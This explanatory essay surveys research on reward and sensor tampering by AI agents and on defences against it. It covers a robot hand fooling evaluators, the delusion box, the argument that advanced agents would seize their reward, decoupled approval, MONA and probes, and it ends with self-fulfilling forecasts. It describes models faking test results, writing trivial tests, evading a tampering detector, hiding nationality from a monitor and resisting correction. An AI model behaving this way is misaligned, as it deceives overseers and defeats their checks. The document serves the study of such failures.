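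The method suits tasks that people can judge easily but would struggle to define. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. In that time, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. So people see very little of what the system does, and they see it on a screen.

The false grasp was convincing because a flat picture gives few clues to depth. OpenAI dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge distances.

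Nobody recorded how the hand found this position, but the method suggests an explanation. Like the untrained Lego arm, the hand at first moves at random and sometimes passes in front of the object. Evaluators prefer clips where this happens to clips of the hand waving in empty space. The model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning makes the position more frequent. A real grasp almost never happens by chance; in the calculation, both p and q were close to zero.

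This process did not need a plan to deceive anyone at any stage. OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators", and the hand did mislead them, but the evaluators had trained it to do so through their own choices between clips. The camera worked throughout and recorded what was in front of it, as it would have done with a photograph taped to the lens.

### The delusion box

The hand found its trick by chance, but theorists have also asked what an agent would do if it understood its situation well and could control its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

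Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it shows what an agent would do to pursue a given goal if its intelligence were unlimited.

The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observations. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

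P > 1/(2 − r).

The agent has to be 77% sure that the box exists when r is 0.7, but only 56% sure when r is 0.2. Here too, the agent needs less certainty when its prospects for honest work are poor, even though nobody in this model can catch it, because the outside world has no access to the box's program.

Ring and Orseau compare this with three agents that pursue something other than reward:

- A goal-seeking agent has to bring about a certain sequence of observations, and the sooner the better. It uses the box to show itself that sequence. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so if honest work takes ten steps and the forgery three, it will use the box once it gives its existence a probability above 1 in 128.
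- A prediction-seeking agent has to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to output something monotonous.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, since observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended, but it would make a poor guard because its goal doesn't include keeping the diamond in the vault.

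The reinforcement learning agent is more worrying than the goal-seeker and the predictor, which blind themselves to the world when they cheat. It needs to overwrite only its reward and can leave its other senses intact. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own program. In a simplified case, the best strategy for a reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box is exactly the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because the box guarantees full reward for as long as the agent survives to use it.

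### Two routes to the reward

A system can also tamper with its reward in two different places without a magic box. Everitt and colleagues distinguish them using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. The agent has a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, meaning that the agent can affect it and it can in turn affect a reward.

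The designers want the agent to work along the path

action → state of the world → reward.

The agent may also be able to affect its reward by altering the program that computes it (action → reward function → reward) or by interfering with that program's inputs (action → sensor → observation → reward).

Small grid worlds illustrate both. The agent has to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In the version with a modifiable reward function, the function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. The agent can correct this by visiting the user's square. Of two other squares, one switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and the other does the same for diamonds. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to set both rewards to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

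In the version with modifiable inputs, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and the agent sees only four squares at a time. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

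The distinction matters because the reward function is easier to inspect than the sensor. The reward function is a program, so its designers can test it on any input. The sensor's input is the state of the world, and nobody can put the world into every possible state to see what the camera would show. Owners who have secured the reward program may still have left the camera open to tampering.

An agent that depends on the same camera as its judges has some reason to keep it working. If a system guarding a vault covers the only camera, neither it nor its judges can see thieves. An agent with its own sensors does not have this reason to leave the camera alone.

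Interfering with a sensor is hard to define, because a camera with a photograph in front of it still shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter to the task. An agent tampers when it pushes that relation outside the range its designers intended. Putting a photograph in front of the camera does this, while turning a camera along with the agent's head does not. The grasping hand is a borderline case by this test, because its designers expected it to move about in front of the camera.

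If a diagram has no such path, the agent has no reason to tamper. A path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason, because the influence along it may be negligible or the agent may be unable to exploit it. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent "may" have tampering as a goal.

### The argument that advanced agents would tamper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to work out its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, but they don't tell it what that something was.

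In the vault, the agent could hypothesize that its reward depends on the diamond being safe, or that it depends on the signal that reaches the agent, however that signal is produced. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence as long as nobody tampers with anything. If the agent tampers and still receives its reward, that counts against the diamond hypothesis. But no observation can count against the signal hypothesis, because every reward the agent observes is a signal that reached it, including a punishment for tampering, which is a low signal.

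The agent can test the hypotheses with little effort. While the diamond is safe on its pedestal, the agent could briefly hang a picture of an empty pedestal in front of the lens. If the reward drops, it depends on what the camera shows. The agent then gets the most reward by controlling the camera's image, or the reward itself.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human does. These include hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
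2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and is likely to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no strong built-in bias against the signal hypothesis and in favour of the one its designers intended.
4. It can test the two against each other at little cost, whichever of them is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably bring it about. Here the achievement is control over the reward.
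6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win, including a contest with people over that control.

Some of these assumptions clearly fail for some systems. An agent that has only seen chess positions would need a much longer description of the world to arrive at "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer that simulates chess" than at "reward comes from winning", so it may well never seriously consider the longer one. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes may not find even a short experiment worthwhile. Designers can use such exceptions deliberately, and Cohen and colleagues discuss several attempts and their worries about each.

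In an article for the technology site The Decoder, the researchers conclude that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". This conclusion needs further assumptions, because an agent in full control of its reward might simply collect it and do nothing else. The agent must also plan far ahead and always be able to make its reward a little safer by taking more resources or removing people who could switch it off. The agents that Ring and Orseau reduced to pure survival are an example of how this might start.

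Catastrophe can happen without tampering. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause one, because human preferences are too complex to write down. They add that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that people can typically fix the objective.

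### Turner's objection

An agent that tests hypotheses about its reward must have some interest in reward. But in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning will not normally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

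He argues that reward shapes the system's network from outside, and that the network need not receive the reward as information or have any concept of it. If a guard never tampered with the camera during training, then training never strengthened tampering. It strengthened whatever led to reward at the time, which might be keeping diamonds safe or keeping doors shut.

Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent fits this account well. It kept following a misleading bot after the agent's rewards turned negative, when an agent that pursued reward should have stopped.

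Astral Codex Ten calls the AI in the vault "a reward-getting machine". On Turner's view, the phrase describes the training process fairly well but the resulting guard poorly. For example, if OpenAI had switched off the reward after training and left the network unchanged, the grasping hand would have kept hovering, because the reward had formed a habit without becoming the hand's goal.

This also shows that Turner's objection is little reassurance to anyone who relies on a camera, because training can reinforce faking the footage as easily as any other habit. Turner disputes only that a system would start tampering because it had worked out that doing so would increase its reward.

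### Replies, and the systems each side covers

Some systems do work out that tampering would bring more reward. A planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, for example, is built to pursue reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient training, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with. Most of the replies to the essay start from systems that the note excludes.

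One of them concerns tasks in which the agent must learn what earns reward as it goes along. For example, an agent might play a series of video games it has never seen, 50 times each. To do well, it must notice when the score goes up, guess why, and act on the guess. An agent that is good at this pursues reward within each game, whatever deeper motive one ascribes to it. It is less clear whether it would do the same outside the games. Advocates of Cohen and colleagues' argument expect a strategy that works in so many games to carry over to other settings. Their critics point out that an agent can pursue points in a game and have no goals beyond it.

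Both sides also draw comparisons with humans, though these settle little. Most people avoid drugs that they know would feel intensely rewarding, which suggests that a creature shaped by reward need not pursue it. But people also have innate drives that they did not learn through reward, and a network trained purely by reinforcement would lack these.

Turner's objection does not apply to the SmartVault in Christiano and colleagues' report, because that system is a planner. It searches for any sequence of actions that leads to a good-looking video, so it could tamper the first time it runs, without ever having been rewarded for tampering. In Astral Codex Ten's version, people train the guard with rewards and punishments. The objection applies to that guard if it does not plan, because it can then learn to help the thief only from episodes in which someone tampered and the observers approved.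 Predicting what such a guard will do requires knowing what happened in training.

Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to agents that keep learning about their reward as they act, plan far ahead, and have a model of the world that includes how their reward is produced. The grasping hand met none of these conditions.

Current language models belong partly to each side. Developers train them largely with policy-gradient methods, but the models can also reason about their situation before they act. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, then invented a summary of an empty file. A model that can do this may find a forgery that training never reinforced, whether or not reward is its goal. How often current models do so is an empirical question.

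A system may even interfere with its reward to protect some other goal. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope, another researcher, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward, "if only to ensure its values aren't updated" in ways it would not endorse. A guard that pursued only the diamond's safety could have a reason to hide a theft from the owners if it expected them to retrain it when they found out.

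## Can sensor tampering be prevented or detected?

The vault's owners can add cameras, change the training so that a forged picture earns the system no reward, or search the system's internal workings for signs that a picture is false. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly in small simulated worlds.

### More cameras

With a second camera in place, a system that fakes the footage has to produce two false pictures that agree. If it covers only one lens, the pictures conflict, and the owners know that something is wrong even if they can't tell which picture to believe. Roger and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at tampering may well leave this kind of inconsistency. When the system simply fails to guard the diamond, the cameras still agree, because they all show an empty pedestal.

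Suppose each forged picture looks wrong to the owners one time in five, independently of the others. The owners then catch 20% of forgeries with one camera, 49% with three and 59% with four. With the rewards used earlier (1 for an accepted picture, −1 for a forgery that the owners catch), tampering has a negative expected reward when the detection rate is above 50%, so four cameras would be enough to make it worse than doing nothing, even for a system that has already failed at the honest task.

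This calculation depends heavily on the cameras being independent. If all four feed one computer, a single change to its software can forge every picture at once, and four cameras may catch no more than one would. If a forged picture looks wrong only one time in a hundred, the owners need 69 independent cameras for a better than 50% chance of catching the tampering, and adding cameras doesn't help at all if the system can forge every picture perfectly. Hiding some of the cameras helps only until the system can work out what they would show.

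Inspectors who check nuclear sites have a similar problem, since someone may have altered their radiation detectors to hide a treaty violation. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes a defence that compares separate detectors of the same type. The inspectors run one detector through many randomly chosen settings, record a spectrum at each, and use the results as a signature for checking another. Random settings make forgery harder because a forger can't prepare a false response to each one in advance. But untampered detectors also differ from one another through manufacture and wear, so the inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept, as would the owners of a vault full of sensors.

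### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary agent that can rewrite its own reward function has an incentive to make it give higher rewards. At time t, the agent plans to maximise the sum of Rₖ(sₖ) over all future times k, where sₖ is the state of the world at time k and Rₖ is the reward function in force at that time, so replacing Rₖ can increase the sum. Current-reward-function optimisation removes this incentive by having the agent maximise the sum of Rₜ(sₖ) instead, which evaluates every future state with the reward function in force at time t.

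Suppose the current function gives 1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock. An ordinary agent could flip the sign for rocks, push in three of them and collect 3. The altered agent scores the same plan with the current function, gets −3, and so doesn't flip the sign.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) outlines an agent that uses recorded data to learn one model of how the world changes and another of the reward, then trains its policy entirely inside the two models. The agent's actions during this training cannot directly alter the stored reward model.

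The agent can still tamper with the camera. If the reward function receives pictures, the agent maximises the sum of Rₜ(f(sₖ)), where f(sₖ) is the camera's picture of the state. Today's function gives a good photograph of a diamond the same score as the diamond itself. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that remedies for reward tampering work by removing links from the causal diagram. This remedy removes the link through the reward function but leaves the link through the sensor. The SmartVault's owners could let the function judge the agent's actions as well as the pictures, but it would then have to recognise a plan to tamper, and the owners use a camera because they can't follow the agent's plans.

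An agent that judges the future by its current reward function can also have a reason to keep its owners from fixing mistakes in that function. If the function wrongly rewards rocks, the agent will count the correction as a loss, provided it foresees that it will act on the corrected version.

### Asking about one action and taking another

Decoupled approval assumes that the agent can corrupt every channel through which it receives feedback, including sensors. A supervisor scores actions by how good their long-term consequences are likely to be, so the agent only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step. In ordinary training, the agent receives a score for the action it has just taken. If that action was tampering, the score is already corrupted. Uesato and colleagues instead have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor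 about the other, and learns only from the answer.

For example, suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. The button adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose the action the agent takes and the action it asks about are chosen independently, and the agent still presses the button half the time. The extra 10 then arrives half the time, regardless of which action the agent asked about. On average, the agent receives 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so working scores 1 higher, as it would without the button.

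The proof generalises this by writing the corrupted score as δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true score for action k in state s, and c is the corruption. If c depends only on the state that the executed action led to, it is independent of k and cancels out of the expected change to the policy, so on average the agent learns as if there had been no tampering.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated 3D world for testing such methods that has no protected channel for reward. The simulator stores each number from the supervisor as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later reading.

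Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the number the supervisor sent by more than 10. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and the second is for policy gradients.

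| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% / 18% | 9.5 / 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% / 6% | 11.9 / 13.7 |
| True reward through a channel the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agents went straight for the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its result shows roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Agents that received approval for the action they had just taken fell in between. They gathered apples as intended, but picked up any block within reach on their way.

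The most instructive result in the table is that the detector failed once an agent was trained against it. The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering, and it caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen in training. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. (The rise from 78% to 84% means little, because ordinary agents varied by about 20 points between runs.) Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system.

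These experiments favored decoupled approval because the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so its approval was accurate. A human supervisor would have to be as accurate while judging actions that nobody carries out. The proof also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for questions about themselves. For example, if an agent persuades its supervisor that covered cameras are safer, the supervisor will then give a higher score whenever it is asked about covering cameras. They concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

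### Short horizons and approval of each step

Many ways of tampering need preparation that earns no reward by itself. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to target multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i with the highest expected total rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T, up to the final step T. A first step that looks useless therefore gets credit for the reward it makes possible later. MONA favours the action with the highest rᵢ + Aᵢ, where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

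One test of MONA is a small version of the camera problem called Camera Dropbox. On a four-by-four grid, the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes in for a reward of 2, minus a small penalty for every step. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not.

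*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural-network agents from the original experiment's released data. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained with MONA blocked it in none and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behavior. So MONA does more than steer exploration away from blocking.

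The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that called the sorting function. It scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model did, but higher on hidden tests.

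In the other test, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor failed to detect this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality in its decisions, so it missed out on the extra reward that doing so would have brought.

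That lost reward is a small example of what an agent can lose under MONA. An agent trained this way won't learn strategies that its overseer can't understand, even brilliant ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be superb. MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. In theory, the agent still does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from each point onwards. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring and repair sufficient.

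MONA does not prevent tampering that takes only one step. An agent that can tape up a photograph and collect the reward in a single action can still learn to do so, much as the approval-trained agents in REALab picked up any block within reach. Developers must therefore choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, but they do not know how few steps a forgery needs.

The overseer also has to avoid basing approval on a simulation of where an action leads. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and using its result as the approval. The smuggling returned because the tone of the summary swayed the copy too. Vault owners would have the same problem if they approved each step after watching a predicted video. They would have to judge the plan itself, which would restrict the guard to plans they understand.

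Heath tried replacing the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from trained classifiers, which is closer to what a developer would have. No agent learned to block the camera, but the best one did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned much. It is still unknown whether imperfect approval stays safe once the agent becomes competent.

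### Telling real successes from fake ones

Owners can try to detect tampering from what goes on inside a model, instead of removing the incentive to tamper. Roger and colleagues built their benchmarks for this purpose. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements, such as the diamond's shine, hardness and printed name. The trusted examples are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. The untrusted ones are harder, and in some of them every measurement is positive although the outcome is bad. A detector has to separate these fake positives from real positives without any labels to learn from. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

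The score is the probability that the detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. All the techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, in the hope that predicting the results of tampering requires the model to represent the tampering somewhere.

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar from the inside to tampering that half failed.
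- Dirtiness probing trains the classifier to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the bet that fakes look stranger than unfamiliar but genuine successes.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all measurements are positive from the activations, then trains a classifier on the trusted examples with what is left.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model, but leaves the untrusted positives out when it learns to predict the combined result.

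| Dataset | What a fake positive looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code removes the diamond and falsifies all three readings | All four techniques beat simple baselines; the best scored 0.93 |
| Generated stories | An AI with a profit target forges the bank's website for the auditor | Probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Edits made for other reasons look like the edits a certain condition should trigger | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true labels |
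| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

On the diamond task, dirtiness probing scored 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues also showed that a developer could set a usable cut-off without labels. When they aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

A plausible explanation for the failure on programs is that ordinary bugs also make tests disagree. A program that doubles its first input instead of adding two numbers will pass tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. If it fails another test, that shows only that the program is wrong. Disagreement between measurements is evidence of tampering only where honest failures rarely cause it. The task was also very hard for these models, and even a probe trained on the true labels did poorly.

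The good results on diamonds may not carry over to real systems. When Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords with random letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models relied more on patterns in the templates than on the logic of the code. Also, no system in these experiments was trying to evade the detector. Given what happened to the detector in REALab, a score of 0.93 on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence of how a probe would perform once training rewards whatever it misses.

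### What the system knows and what a person would infer

Using probes to detect tampering is a special case of what Christiano and colleagues call eliciting latent knowledge. For the vault, they want a second model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" by reading the predictor's internal state, which should contain any information about tampering.

People can train a reporter by having it answer questions about situations they understand and correcting its mistakes. Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor has represented about the diamond. The human simulator works out what the camera would show, then answers as a person watching that footage would. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the direct translator as mapping the predictor's whole model of the world onto the person's, and the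 human simulator as mapping only the observations and filling in the rest by reasoning as the person would.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer from the predictor's internal state, and their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person. If people label only the cases they judge correctly, both answers match every label, so training does not favor either one. Adding cases that fool people makes things worse, because people will label them incorrectly. The human simulator matches even those labels, since it predicts how people label, but the direct translator does not.

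More cameras and better-equipped judges reduce the number of cases that people misjudge, but the human simulator can also predict what people would conclude with the new equipment. Training must therefore favour the direct translator through something other than the labels, such as a method that penalises some kinds of reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for such methods. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the pictures are the same. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage, and then describe that situation. Its answers would vary widely but contain nothing that the predictor knows and the person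 doesn't. The counterexample shows that the method can fail, which is enough to rule it out for ARC's purposes, but it doesn't show that real training would produce such a reporter.

There is some evidence that models' knowledge of what is true can be found. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a model's activations that track truth without labels. It proposes training a model under judges of varying quality, telling it each time how good the judge is, and then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal judge. This encourages the model to learn how answers change as judges improve. But a model could also learn to predict what a somewhat better judge would conclude, and a good enough forgery would fool that judge too.

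## How can a forecaster score well by changing what it forecasts?

A system that guards a vault has to act on the world, which gives it the means to interfere with its camera. One way to avoid this problem is to build an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Its owners can keep it away from machinery and networks, and they decide for themselves what to do with its answers. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but still potentially dangerous.

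An oracle that makes forecasts also looks easy to specify. Its owners can check a forecast by waiting to see what happens, without having to judge a picture or follow a complicated plan. Statisticians have long had proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probabilities it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that such rules could serve as an oracle's objective, but that the theory behind them assumes forecasts do not influence the events they predict.

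### Three routes to a good score

Suppose an oracle forecasts that a bank will fail this month, and its score depends on whether an official register lists the bank as failed at the end of the month. The oracle can improve its score by learning more about the bank, which is what its owners want, but it can also improve it in three other ways.

A forecaster that predicts a bank's failure can cause it if customers see the forecast and withdraw their money. If the forecaster has access to the payment system, it can also act on the bank directly, for example by blocking its payments. Or it can change the bank's entry in the register to show a failure that didn't happen.

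Confining the oracle makes the last two routes much harder, since both need some access to the world besides the answer. It does nothing to block the route through readers, because the answer itself influences them, and people built the oracle so they could read its answers.

The three routes also leave different traces. If the oracle alters the register, the register is wrong, and anyone who visits the bank can find that out. If it causes the failure through its readers or by blocking payments, the bank really has failed, and checking the forecast against the facts will confirm it. Insider trading differs from all three routes. An insider who bets on a military strike because someone told him about it knows more than other people do, but he hasn't changed the event or the record.

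### The Paris weather sensor

A suspected case of tampering with the record became public in April 2026. It involved human gamblers, and no AI system is known to have played a part. On the website Polymarket, people bet on real-world events, including the highest temperature in Paris each day. The site settled the Paris bets with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, owned by the national weather service, Météo-France.

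Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature at the station jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Both jumps set the day's highest reading. On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, and then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume.

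According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet. The odds were about 180 to 1, presumably because other traders thought the day's high had already passed. At those odds, a gambler who tampers with the sensor breaks even if the tampering works once in 181 attempts, ignoring the risk of arrest. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike.

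Reports differ on the winnings and on the date of the second spike. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report winnings of $14,000 for 6 April and $20,000 for 15 April. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, puts the profit on 6 April at almost €30,000 and dates the second spike to 19 April. That date is probably a mistake, since the other reports agree on 15 April, and Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April.

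The story that somebody pointed a hairdryer at the sensor is a rumour from internet forums, where others suggested a lighter. Météo-France had better grounds for suspicion. It told DL News that it had complained to the airport police because of "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. According to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator ANJ, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the national office for combating cybercrime. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. It mentioned the weather bets, but said only that the sensors "may have been hacked". A spokesperson told Reuters that the site would stay blocked for as long as it broke French rules (Kar-Gupta, 2026, *France blocks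 access to Polymarket website*).

If someone did heat the sensor, this was measurement tampering of the same kind as the photograph in front of the lens. The thermometer would have correctly measured the air around it, but that air would no longer have been a good guide to the weather in Paris. Readings from neighbouring stations exposed the discrepancy, as extra cameras might in the vault, but the winners still collected. Mealha reports that Polymarket neither cancelled the contracts nor refunded the bets. After the move to Le Bourget, a cheat would have to heat a different sensor, but the bets still depended on a single site.

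People who had nothing to do with the bets also used the station's data. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the odd readings, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on it for takeoffs and landings, and that a mistake can be dangerous.

(Reports about betting sites often use "oracle" for the data feed that settles a bet. In that sense the weather station was part of the oracle, but the word has nothing to do with Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's question-answering AI.)

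### Can a public forecast be right?

Now suppose the oracle touches neither the bank nor the register, and a newspaper publishes its forecast. If the forecast gives the bank a probability p of failing, the bank's actual chance of failing is

f(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p.

The bank starts with a 60% chance of failing, and publishing a forecast moves that chance four-fifths of the way towards the forecast. A forecast of 0% reassures customers and lowers the chance to 12%. Each 10 points added to the forecast frighten enough customers to add 8 points to the chance. The formula is an instance of the "drift" model that Chan (2022) uses for self-fulfilling forecasts in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

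An honest forecaster has to find a number that is still correct after people have read it. Such a forecast is self-consistent, meaning that f(p) = p. Here p = 0.12 + 0.8p, so 0.2p = 0.12 and p = 0.6. If the newspaper prints 60%, the bank has a 60% chance of failing.

If people react to every forecast, each correction might set off a new reaction that makes the corrected forecast wrong too. Two papers from 1954 showed that a self-consistent public forecast, one that stays correct after people react to it, exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed this for prices. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, showed it for elections, where a published poll may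 draw voters to the likely winner (the bandwagon effect) or to the likely loser (the underdog effect).

With two possible outcomes, the proof uses the difference f(p) − p. At p = 0 the difference is at least 0, because f(0) is a probability. At p = 1 it is at most 0, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. For more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result. If the real chances also always move by less than the forecast does, as in the bank example, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast.

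If the chance of an event jumps when the published forecast changes slightly, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a central bank rescues a commercial bank whenever its published chance of failure is at least 50%. The bank has a 10% chance of failing with a rescue and a 70% chance without one. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, because the real chance is 70%, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, because the real chance is 10%. If the central bank instead made a rescue gradually more likely as the forecast rose from 40% to 60%, so that the chance of failure fell steadily from 70% to 10%, a forecast of 47.5% would be exactly right.

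The 1954 results are reassuring for a forecaster that wants to be right and knows how people will react, but they don't show that one seeking a good score will choose the self-consistent forecast.

### The scores in the bank example

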